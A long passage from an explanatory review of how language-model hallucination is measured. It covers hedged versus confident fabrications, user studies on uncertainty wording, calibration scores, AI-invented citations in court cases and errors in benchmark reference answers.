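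Part of the fall follows from the rule. Adding another version of the prompt can only move a question out of the confabulation group, never into it. If a model admitted uncertainty on one version in ten, at random, eleven versions would give a 69% chance of at least one admission. Real replies to similar prompts are not independent, so the true effect would be smaller, but the share of confabulations will still tend to shrink as researchers try more prompts.

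The rule can also err by counting an abstention as a hallucination. Suppose the model first replies "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase of the question correctly. Under the formal definition, any first reply that isn't correct can lead to the label "semantic illusion", so this question counts as a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues also treat hedged guesses inconsistently. They define expressed uncertainty to include replies such as "I am not sure but maybe", but their detailed definitions flag a reply as uncertain only if the model refuses to answer or gives a confidence score of zero. A false guess with a stated confidence of 20% could therefore be counted as a committed answer.

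Despite these problems, the method is a good way to find out why a model was wrong, and about ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels (κ ≈ 0.8 against the labels from all 30). It makes sense to code the first reply by its own wording, since that is what the user sees, and then use the paraphrases to investigate the cause.

The labels also show a flaw in some hallucination detectors. Kim and colleagues ran seven detectors that treat signs of uncertainty as signs of error. Under the answer-only instructions, the detectors gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to questions with expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. Results varied widely between detectors, but the order suggests that a detector can appear to work by flagging replies that already express uncertainty. When the prompt invited the model to say "I don't know", the same detectors missed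 half of the remaining confabulations.

### Scoring certainty automatically

Coding thousands of sentences by hand is slow, so some researchers use a program to give each one a certainty score. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, several language models rate the confidence of each statement, using a set of phrases that people have already rated as a guide. The ratings are averaged into a score from 0 to 1, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. The score preserves the difference between "likely" and "possibly", but calculating a rate of confident errors still requires choosing a cut-off.

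In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) scored model output automatically across subjects. They asked 18 models to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts, 500 from each of five fields. Seven of the models were general models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on scientific text.

The researchers measured two kinds of certainty. A program scored the certainty of each sentence's wording from 1 to 6, and they averaged the scores over the paragraph. For the model's internal certainty, they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word fragment it wrote, so a result closer to zero means greater certainty.

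The main finding was that the fine-tuned models were less certain internally but more assertive in their wording, though the differences were small. The median wording score was 4.87 for scientific models and 4.84 for general ones, a gap of 0.15 standard deviations. The median internal score was −0.154 for scientific models and −0.125 for general ones, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 86% and 88% per word fragment.

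The finding is also less general than it sounds. Comparing each scientific model with the general model it came from gives a mixed picture:

| Scientific model | Wording, compared with its base model | Internal certainty, compared with its base model |
|---|---|---|
| S1-Base-8B | More assertive | Lower |
| SciTulu-7B | More assertive | Lower |
| S1-Base-32B | More assertive | Higher |
| SciTulu-70B | More assertive | Higher |
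| SciLitLLM1.5-7B | Less assertive | Lower |
| SciLitLLM1.5-14B | Less assertive | Higher |
| OpenScholar-8B | No clear difference | Lower |

Only two of the seven models, both small, show the main pattern of more assertive wording with lower internal certainty. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. This could be true of those two models, but it doesn't describe the group as a whole.

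Both kinds of certainty stayed about the same across engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Support for the models' claims varied more. On a measure that checks claims against web pages, life sciences scored highest and arts and humanities lowest. Taken at face value, this means the models' wording was just as certain in subjects where fewer of their claims held up. Abu Ahmad and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't necessarily mean more false claims, because good evidence is harder to find in some fields. Across individual paragraphs, assertive wording had almost no correlation with any measure of accuracy.

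However, the study's design may have hidden some real differences in hedging. The models were prompted to write a paragraph containing only factual scientific claims, which discourages phrases like "I think". All 18 models had average wording scores between 4.75 and 4.91 on the six-point scale, so there was little variation to correlate with other measures.

Averaging over a paragraph also hides individual hedges. If nine sentences score 4.9 and one scores 2.9, the average is 4.7, barely different from a paragraph with no hedge. But the hedged sentence might contain the only false claim. These scores can show whether a model's general tone changes between subjects, but they can't give a subject's confident error rate, because they don't link the wording of each claim to whether it is true.

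### Wording and internal uncertainty

When a model words a false answer confidently, its internal confidence in that answer may be low or high. Better hedging could expose the error only when internal confidence is low, because wording that accurately reflected high confidence would still be confident.

Researchers can't observe this certainty directly, so they estimate it. One method uses word probabilities, but these also fall when a model is choosing between synonyms such as "began" and "started". Another is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A model's wording may not match either the consistency or the truth of its answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how to bring on a sneeze. Its answers agreed with each other and were correct (the reference answer is to look into sunlight), but it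 added "I think" and "not completely confident", so a score based on its wording rated its confidence as low.

Studies have more often found overconfidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Kim and colleagues likewise found that models gave high confidence scores to wrong answers, and scores near zero mostly when they declined to answer. Asking for a percentage therefore added little information beyond the wording of the answers.

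Training may help with errors that a model is unsure about. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 fine-tuning method that brought a model's hedging closer to its uncertainty. The remaining 4% of confabulations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues are a harder problem, because the models answered every version of the prompt wrongly and never accepted the invitation to say "I don't know".

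## Why confident and hedged fabrications differ in risk

A hedge can reduce harm only by changing what the reader does. A false answer causes damage when the reader acts on it without checking and the action goes badly. For example, if a lawyer cites an invented case in a filing, the client may lose, but looking the case up first would take only a few minutes.

The expected harm from an answer is

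expected harm = P(false) × P(acted on unchecked, given the wording) × severity

The second factor is the share of false answers with a given wording, confident or hedged, that readers act on without checking. Severity is the average harm from acting on one of these answers, in money or any other unit. The total for a subject is the sum of the separate results for confident and hedged fabrications.

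### Fewer fabrications, more risk

Suppose readers act on 60% of confident fabrications without checking, but on only 20% of hedged ones. These numbers are invented.

| Per 100 questions | Software | Tax law |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrications | 4 | 10 |
| Hedged fabrications | 16 | 2 |
| All fabrications | 20 | 12 |
| Fabrications acted on unchecked | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Cost of each one acted on | $100 | $1,000 |
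| Expected harm | $560 | $6,400 |

The model fabricates more often about software, but readers act on more of its fabrications about tax because most of those are confident. A tax mistake also costs more, so the expected harm is about 11 times as large for tax as for software. A firm that looked only at the fabrication rates would spend its checking time on software instead of tax.

The chance of acting on a falsehood also depends on the subject. Code that calls an invented function usually fails the first time someone runs it, but an invented tax exemption may go unnoticed until an audit.

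The 20% for hedged fabrications matters a great deal here, and it assumes that readers take hedges seriously.

### An experiment on "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how readers respond to hedges. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. Everyone could search the web. Most also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, but actually taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

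One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw a hedge on a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal wording ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer was the same for everyone.

| Group | People | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
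| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, a statistically significant gain. The four-point gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Neither group did better than people without AI, but the researchers had ensured that half of the AI's answers were wrong, which makes that comparison unfavorable to the AI.

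An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the AI was right. The next table gives the share of readers who went along with its answer:

| Hedge | AI's answer | Followed without a hedge | Followed with a hedge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | True | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 |
| First person | False | 56.4% | 48.0% | −8.4 |
| Impersonal | True | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 |
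| Impersonal | False | 67.2% | 52.0% | −15.2 |

Both kinds of hedge lowered reliance on false answers more than on true ones. Each reader saw only four false answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even with a hedge, about half the readers gave the AI's false answer. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, since people without AI got 35.3% of the same questions wrong.

The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were false. They probably worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, readers said they had done their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. A search usually confirms a true answer and sometimes exposes a false one, which would explain why hedging stopped more people from following false answers than true ones.

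The first-person hedges also seem to have made readers more careful with unhedged answers. When the AI gave a false answer without a hedge, the group shown first-person hedges got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. This is encouraging, because people might have trusted unhedged answers more once they knew that the system sometimes expressed doubt.

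However, hedging makes readers less accurate when the answer is true. First-person hedges lowered readers' accuracy by 3.0 points on true answers and raised it by 8.4 points on false ones, so they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of hedged answers are false (3.0/11.4). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, which is well above both thresholds. But if a model is right 95% of the time and hedges at random, its hedges would make readers slightly less accurate.

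People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to leave out first-person hedges, even though this wording helped users most.

### What readers can tell from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person rated 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

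In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same AUROC score as Sadi and colleagues (0.5 is chance). The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' confidence scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

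In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of varying length that expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent argument may offset some of the effect of a hedge at the start.

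Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

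The two studies' results are consistent if hedges help mainly by prompting readers to check the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues let people search the web, but Steyvers and colleagues told people to use their own knowledge and the model's reply. People who know an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one. A hedge may therefore do little good in a field where readers can't easily check, perhaps because the sources are behind a paywall.

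### A follow-up in 2026

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) closely followed the 2024 medical experiment but displayed uncertainty as numbers or colours instead of hedging phrases. Their 192 participants had university degrees but did not work in medicine. They answered eight medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

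None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without any display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. The researchers also found no sign that the displays changed how much more readers agreed with true answers than with false ones. Shading the words increased overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%.

Displaying scores for each reasoning step reduced outside checking. Readers opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer's reliability themselves and felt less need for outside sources. But the model produced the scores, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

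This result shows that expressing uncertainty can reduce checking, which would increase the second factor in the risk formula. It doesn't overturn the 2024 finding, because a percentage beside a reasoning step is quite different from "I'm not sure, but".

The exact phrase matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with various short expressions: 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". These differences are far larger than those in the medical experiment, where the hedges introduced a full answer with links to sources, so readers had other reasons to believe it. The percentages in the table are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase.

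All of these participants answered set questions for a small fee. A patient asking about a new symptom might take a hedge more seriously, and an office worker asking the fiftieth question of the week might not notice it.

Using the first-person results in the invented example changes its outcome. If readers act on 56.4% of confident fabrications and 48.0% of hedged ones, they act on 9.9 fabrications per 100 software questions and 6.6 per 100 tax questions. The difference in wording no longer offsets the larger number of software fabrications. Tax law still has the higher expected harm, at $6,600 compared with about $990, but now only because each mistake costs more.

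### How a hedge can fail

If a model hedges every answer, the hedges don't help the reader decide which ones to check. Ideally, a model would hedge only its false answers, but models can't separate them from true ones that well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation), most results for realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring the rate down to 5%.

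The same limit applies if the model hedges those answers instead of withholding them. Out of 100 answers, it would have to hedge about 38 true ones and about 23 false ones, leaving 39 unhedged answers with about two errors. A reader who checked the 61 hedged answers would find that most were true. After enough unnecessary checks, some readers would probably start to ignore the hedges.

Hedges also tend to disappear when someone copies an answer. A person who pastes "Polk County" into a report can easily leave out "I think it was", so the next reader sees a confident claim. Researchers code the model's original wording, but the risk depends on what the last reader sees.

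A hedged fabrication still costs the reader time to check, particularly if it is an invented citation, and the formula leaves this out. If a check costs c and always finds the error, it is worth making when

P(false, given the wording) × severity > c

Suppose a check costs $10 and, as in the study by Sadi and colleagues, 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones are wrong. If acting on a false answer would cost $20, the expected loss is $12.80 for a hedged answer, which is worth checking, and $8 for an unhedged one, which is not. If acting on a false answer would cost $1,000, both are worth checking. Hedges are therefore most useful for deciding what to check when the stakes are modest or time is short. In a high-stakes subject, trusting such a model's unhedged answers is a mistake even if its hedges are informative.

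### Whether a hedged falsehood should count

Kim, Gal and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. They use confidence as the criterion because the common definition, a false statement that sounds plausible, excludes almost no errors, since nearly everything a modern model writes sounds plausible. They argue that a confident error is more dangerous than a hedged one because it gives the reader no cue to check.

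SimpleQA's rule of judging content alone also has a reasonable basis, since a hedge doesn't make a false statement any less false.

The risk formula offers a way to compare the two rules. If severity is the same, the weight of a hedged fabrication relative to a confident one is

weight = P(acted on unchecked, if hedged) / P(acted on unchecked, if confident)

Excluding hedged errors sets this weight at 0, and judging content alone sets it at 1. The experiments measured reliance or agreement, not unchecked action, but they give a rough idea of the true value:

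| Comparison | Relied on, if confident | Relied on, if hedged | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Relying on the Unreliable*: "I'm sure it's" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 88% | 4% | 0.05 |
| Kim, Liao and colleagues: false answers, impersonal hedge | 67.2% | 52.0% | 0.77 |
| Kim, Liao and colleagues: false answers, first-person hedge | 56.4% | 48.0% | 0.85 |

The two medical weights are probably too high, because some readers would have given the wrong answer without the AI. Subtracting the 35.3% who were wrong on their own lowers the weights to about 0.5 and 0.6. Excluding hedged fabrications is therefore a good approximation for a short answer with a very strong hedge. For a full answer with a mild hedge and links, excluding them ignores at least half the risk, and judging content alone is at least about as accurate.

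A third option is to score the model's stated confidence against the truth. Steyvers and colleagues use the expected calibration error, which puts answers into groups with similar stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Calibration error rewards a model for stating its uncertainty accurately, but it can rank a riskier model above a safer one. Suppose model A assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, so its calibration error is zero. Model B assigns 90% confidence to each of its 100 answers and gets 80 right, so its error is 0.10. If readers act on 48% of A's false answers and 56.4% of B's, they act on about 19 false answers from A and 11 from B, so B does less harm despite its worse calibration.

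The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better. Model A scores 0.24 and model B scores 0.17, which ranks them in the same order as their risk. A confident falsehood gets a larger penalty than a doubtful one, but squaring determines the size of that penalty, regardless of how readers behave. The score also treats an invented drug dose the same as an invented football result, and it requires a numerical probability, while models usually express doubt in words.

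None of the three approaches gives the right weight for every reader. Publishing the rates of confident and hedged fabrications separately is more useful than any combined score, because a hospital and a quiz website can then apply their own estimates of how often people check answers and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Invented cases in court

The whole sequence has also played out outside the laboratory, in court filings. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, mostly in cases where people represented themselves. The figure comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

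Charlotin's site, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill, which recorded the count two days later. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The material is usually an invented citation, but the site also covers other false arguments that AI produced.

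*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, shows how a false claim can go unnoticed despite several chances to catch it. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he then filed a proposed reply that cited one more invented case.

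In February 2026, the judge found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case without a trial. In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She said she did not object to lawyers using AI for research, only to his repeated refusal to verify the results. The outcome was so severe mostly because of that failure to check, since someone could have looked up all 60 cases before filing at a small fraction of the eventual cost.

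Sometimes the court itself acts on the false claim. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that contained an invented appeal decision and made-up extracts from the legislation at issue. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft the order. In October 2026, the appeals court vacated the judge's injunction and moved the case to another judge.

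These records prove that the harm occurs, but they can't show how often models fabricate, because nobody knows how many filings use AI or how many citations it has supplied. The records also include only fabrications that someone noticed and a court then discussed.

National Magazine (2026), a Canadian legal publication, reports 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and April 2026. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of those decisions. The same events could therefore produce a count of 249, 138 or 102, depending on what is counted.

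Growth in the count is also hard to interpret. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, or about three a day, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). From then until October 2026, it grew by about five a day. Better detection could explain some of the increase, but eDiscovery Today asks why, in that case, people have not found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair question, though few people have a reason to reread briefs from closed cases.

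The number of recorded incidents can rise while the fabrication rate falls. Suppose that in one year lawyers file 100,000 briefs written with AI, 2% contain an invented case, and courts notice a tenth of those. That gives 200 recorded incidents. If lawyers file 500,000 such briefs the next year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts notice a fifth of those, the number of recorded incidents rises to 1,000 even though the fabrication rate has halved.

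The records are also poor for comparing models or wording. Social Science Space examined the database up to mid-December 2025 and found that most entries did not identify the model. The entries also generally record what the party filed, not the conversation that produced it. If a model wrote "I am not certain this case exists" above a citation and the lawyer copied only the citation, the brief would look the same as if the model had been confident.

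## Deciding whether a claim is fabricated

A court treats a citation as invented only after someone has searched for the case and failed to find it. Researchers who measure hallucination rates make the same kind of decision thousands of times. Careful people sometimes disagree about the same evidence, and their decisions can greatly change the measured rate.

### One sentence, two labellers

Suppose a model answers a question about *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas case about a farm, with this sentence: "The court decided this landmark case in 1963, and it concerned a 79-acre farm in Polk County that the Diehls had leased from the Lovelesses." Two labellers, Ann and Ben, have to decide how much of it is fabricated.

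Ann and Ben start by splitting the sentence into single claims. Ann lists five: the year, the landmark status, the size of the farm, the county and the lease. Ben keeps "a 79-acre farm in Polk County" as one claim, so he lists four. If the county were the only error, Ann would find an error rate of 20% and Ben 25%.

Then they add back the context that the sentence leaves out. Both take "the court" to mean the Arkansas Supreme Court. The case began in the Faulkner Chancery Court, so a labeller who saw this sentence alone might pick that court and look for a different date.

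They also have to decide which claims can be checked. Ann drops "landmark" because she considers it an opinion, but Ben keeps it because textbooks or later rulings might describe the case that way.

When they search for evidence, both find Justice McFaddin's opinion, which puts the farm in Faulkner County. The opinion dates from 1962, but the AA-Omniscience question about the case says 1963. (A case can have two dates, for instance if the court later rules on a request for a rehearing.) Ann follows the opinion. Ben has seen the later year in print and accepts it. Their verdicts are:

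| Claim | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Decided in 1963 | False | True |
| A landmark case | Dropped | Unverifiable |
| 79 acres | True | Joined to the county |
| In Polk County | False | False |
| Leased from the Lovelesses | True | True |
| Hallucination rate | 50% (2/4) | 25% (1/4) |

If Ben counted the unverifiable claim as a hallucination, his rate would also be 50%. He and Ann would then report the same rate even though they disagree about the year and the landmark status.

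Programs now do most of this checking. FActScore (2023) popularised breaking a long answer into "atomic" facts and checking each one. SAFE (2024) added web search. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, runs five searches, and checks whether the results support it. The HalluHard grader (Fan et al., 2026) can also open the cited documents.

Splitting replies into claims seems to be the easier part to automate. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract claims from ten replies and compared the results with their program's. Both students extracted the same 120 claims, and the program found all of those plus eight more. Seven of the eight were valid but had been missed by one or both students, and one was a mistake.

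However, the program's instructions define what counts as a claim, and they exclude "hedging, or expressions of uncertainty." A sentence such as "I think the court allowed this testimony" might therefore never reach the grader, even if it is false. HalluHard's rates probably describe confident claims better than hedged ones.

### Claims that nobody can settle

A claim is unverifiable if the checker finds neither support for it nor evidence against it. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied groups of six models that exchanged answers to trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions. Of 85,022 claims, the study labelled 77,293 as supported, 5,540 as hallucinated and 2,189 as unverifiable. There are three ways to turn those counts into a rate:

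| Treatment of unverifiable claims | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not hallucinated | 65 / 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Leave them out | 65 / 974 | 6.7% |
| Count them as hallucinated | 91 / 1,000 | 9.1% |

If the other labels are right, the true share of false claims is between 6.5% and 9.1%. The middle figure assumes that unverifiable claims are false as often as verifiable ones. It is probably too low, since one common reason a claim can't be verified is that a model made it up.

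A single paper can support both a broad and a narrow definition of hallucination. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), a study of models that exchange answers, lists unverifiable content as a kind of hallucination, but its formula counts a claim only if it is "unsupported and incorrect".

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial tasks, combines hallucinated and unverified claims into one "unconfirmed" rate. For the model Kimi K3, this rate stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% whether answers contained few claims or many. But the share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the quarter of answers with the fewest claims to 81% in the quarter with the most. An analyst can use these figures to judge how much still needs checking, but they don't show how many of the claims were false.

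The test can also help identify which answers to check by hand. In every configuration in *AgenticFinBench*, the worst-affected tenth of the questions contained 38% to 93% of the unconfirmed claims. A human checker could settle a large share of the doubtful cases by closely reading only the answers to those questions.

The range can be far wider when records are thin. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checks a model-written autobiography, which has an entry for each of 366 days, against records from the life it describes. The records verified 12 entries and contradicted 19. Counting only the contradicted entries as failures gives a failure rate of 5%, while counting every entry that wasn't verified gives 97%.

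The way unverifiable claims are counted can also change which subject looks worse. Suppose 6% of a model's claims about software are false and 1% are unverifiable, while in medicine 4% are false and 6% are unverifiable. Software looks worse if only false claims count (6% against 4%), but medicine looks worse if both kinds do (10% against 7%). Publishing the three counts separately lets readers decide whether to include unverifiable claims.

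### Why a missing source is harder to prove than a wrong date

A signed opinion from 1962 is enough to refute the claim that a court decided a case in 1975, but the only evidence that a research paper doesn't exist is a search that found nothing.

A failed search is more likely to mean that a paper was invented when the search is thorough and models often invent sources. Suppose a model cites 1,000 papers, of which 900 are real and 100 are invented, and a checker can find 95% of the real ones. The checker will fail to find the 100 invented papers and 45 real ones, so about 31% of the papers it can't find exist. In a field where the checker can find only 80% of real papers, that share rises to about 64%.

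In HalluHard's legal questions, the grader wrongly failed a model's citation of *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 339 F.3d 388, because it found the opinion online but could not confirm the volume and page numbers. A human checker confirmed that the case and the page numbers were right. Fan and colleagues found that the grader most often made such mistakes about legal references because its web search returned too little evidence.

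HalluHard's rules count a claim as a hallucination if the grader can't verify that a legal authority exists, or can't tell which of several the citation refers to, but not if the grader finds the right page and the website refuses access. The label for a real document behind a paywall can therefore depend on whether the search engine lists it.

Some references are easier to rule out because they give an exact location to check. The citation 339 F.3d 388 points to page 388 of a particular volume, so a checker who finds a different case there has refuted the citation. A software package name can be checked in a similar way if there is a complete public index of packages. A vague reference such as "Smith, 2019" is harder to rule out because it doesn't specify where to look.

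A missing record is even weaker evidence of fabrication when the claim is about someone's private life. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* lists nine recurring false premises in the generated text, such as children who did not exist. One item concerned the person's education, but the person confirmed that this part was real. The item remains in the table to document the correction.

*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts invented for the benchmark. Because these concepts are known in advance not to exist, any confident description of one is a fabrication. This works as long as nobody else has used the name for something real.

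It is less clear whether invented concepts are a good substitute for obscure real ones. *PhantomBench* reports that models behave very similarly on both. Fan and colleagues found that, on their short questions, models abstained more on imaginary papers and artworks and made more errors on real but obscure ones. The two tests used different kinds of items, which may explain the conflict. Still, a model's result on invented terms is weak evidence about its error rate on rare diseases or little-known rulings.

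### Errors in the reference answers

Labellers can skip most of these searches when the questions are short, because the test makers have already stored an answer, but the labellers then have to trust that answer. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, even though two trainers had agreed on every answer.

When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, a model grader marked 56 of the answers as incorrect. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56:

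| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader was wrong and the trainer was right | 15 |
| The trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The trainer contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
| The question or the reference answer was faulty | 28 |

The 3% estimate is based on the last row. One question was ambiguous between driving and flying distance. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, and two well-known websites gave different dates. A third had two right answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

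If 3% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, it hardly matters for a model that gets 40% right, but it matters a lot for one that gets nearly everything right. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. If 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, they could account for more than half of the 4.9% that the model missed.

Haas and colleagues found more conflicts when they built SimpleQA Verified. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left. They then removed 145 of these (12%), 101 because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed and 44 because the sources gave numbers too far from the stored answer. They also corrected some stored answers and dates.

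The 12% doesn't mean that the 3% estimate was four times too low. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong reference answer is very likely to pass that filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Selecting for difficulty tends to raise the share of faulty questions, so the hardest tests need the most careful checking.

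Cleaning the questions raised scores even though the models had not changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, a balance between accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when Haas and colleagues removed the conflicting questions, and to 58.4 when they gave each numerical answer an acceptable range. They then removed the easiest questions, which lowered the score to 55.6, close to the 55.1 it had on the original test. Two versions of a test can therefore give similar overall scores but differ greatly in how many correct answers they mark as false.

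### How close a number has to be

The ranges replaced a rule that an answer must match the stored number to its last significant figure. For example, one question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions and agencies in 2019. The stored answer is 8,282, and a model answered 8,333. That was incorrect under the old rule but is correct under the new one, because any number from 8,199 to 8,365 passes.

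The allowance depends on the size and kind of number. Small counts must match exactly, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. This is sensible for a population or a budget, where good sources often differ, but it also lets some guesses through. For example, the grader accepts any figure between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157 for a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A model that had learned only that the castle gets about two million visitors a year could invent the other digits and have a fair chance of passing.

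A strict rule counts some reasonable answers as fabrications, and a loose one counts some fabrications as correct, so the rule should depend on the subject. A 1% error in a town's population is harmless, but a 1% error in a section number points a lawyer to the wrong law.

AA-Omniscience kept the rule about the last significant figure, and the examples in its grading prompt don't apply it consistently. Jackson and colleagues give these, among others:

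| Stored answer | Reply | Grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100.2 million | Correct | Right to the last significant figure |
| 28 (in millions of dollars) | 28.1 million | Partial | More detail than the question requires |
| 1.73 m | 1.75 | Correct | The question already specifies metres |
| NAS | NAS, followed by what the letters stand for | Correct | Contains everything required |

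The first two replies both add a decimal place and round to the stored number, but only one gets full credit. The third example is meant to show that a missing unit doesn't matter, but 1.75 doesn't match 1.73 to the last digit. (Haas and colleagues use 1.74 in their version of this example, with a range that ends there.) The fourth reply adds detail without losing credit. A grader that follows these examples has no clear rule for a profit of 54.3 million when the stored answer is 54, so two models could easily grade it differently.

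Stricter grading can lower both a model's accuracy and its published hallucination rate, even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all responses not graded correct, so the rate is 50% (20/40). If the grader marks five of the correct answers as partial, the denominator grows and the rate falls to 44% (20/45).

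The same difficulty arises when a reply denies that something exists. Under SimpleQA Verified's instructions, "Barack Obama does not have any children" is incorrect, but a reply that the model can't find information about his children counts as not attempted. Replies often fall between the two. Asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, one model replied that it couldn't find such a player and that he might have played at a lower level. The original grader graded such replies inconsistently.

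### How often graders agree with people

Someone has to check whether automatic graders are right. Fan and colleagues had two students label more than 120 claims from replies to research questions, which took around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim. At that rate, one person would need more than 350 hours to check the 4,500 claims that HalluHard can draw from a single model in law, research and medicine, which is why researchers rely on automatic graders.

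The students judged whether each reference was real and whether it supported the claim. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic graders with the labels on which the students agreed:

| Comparison | Is the reference real? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Student with student | 93.5% | 92.5% |
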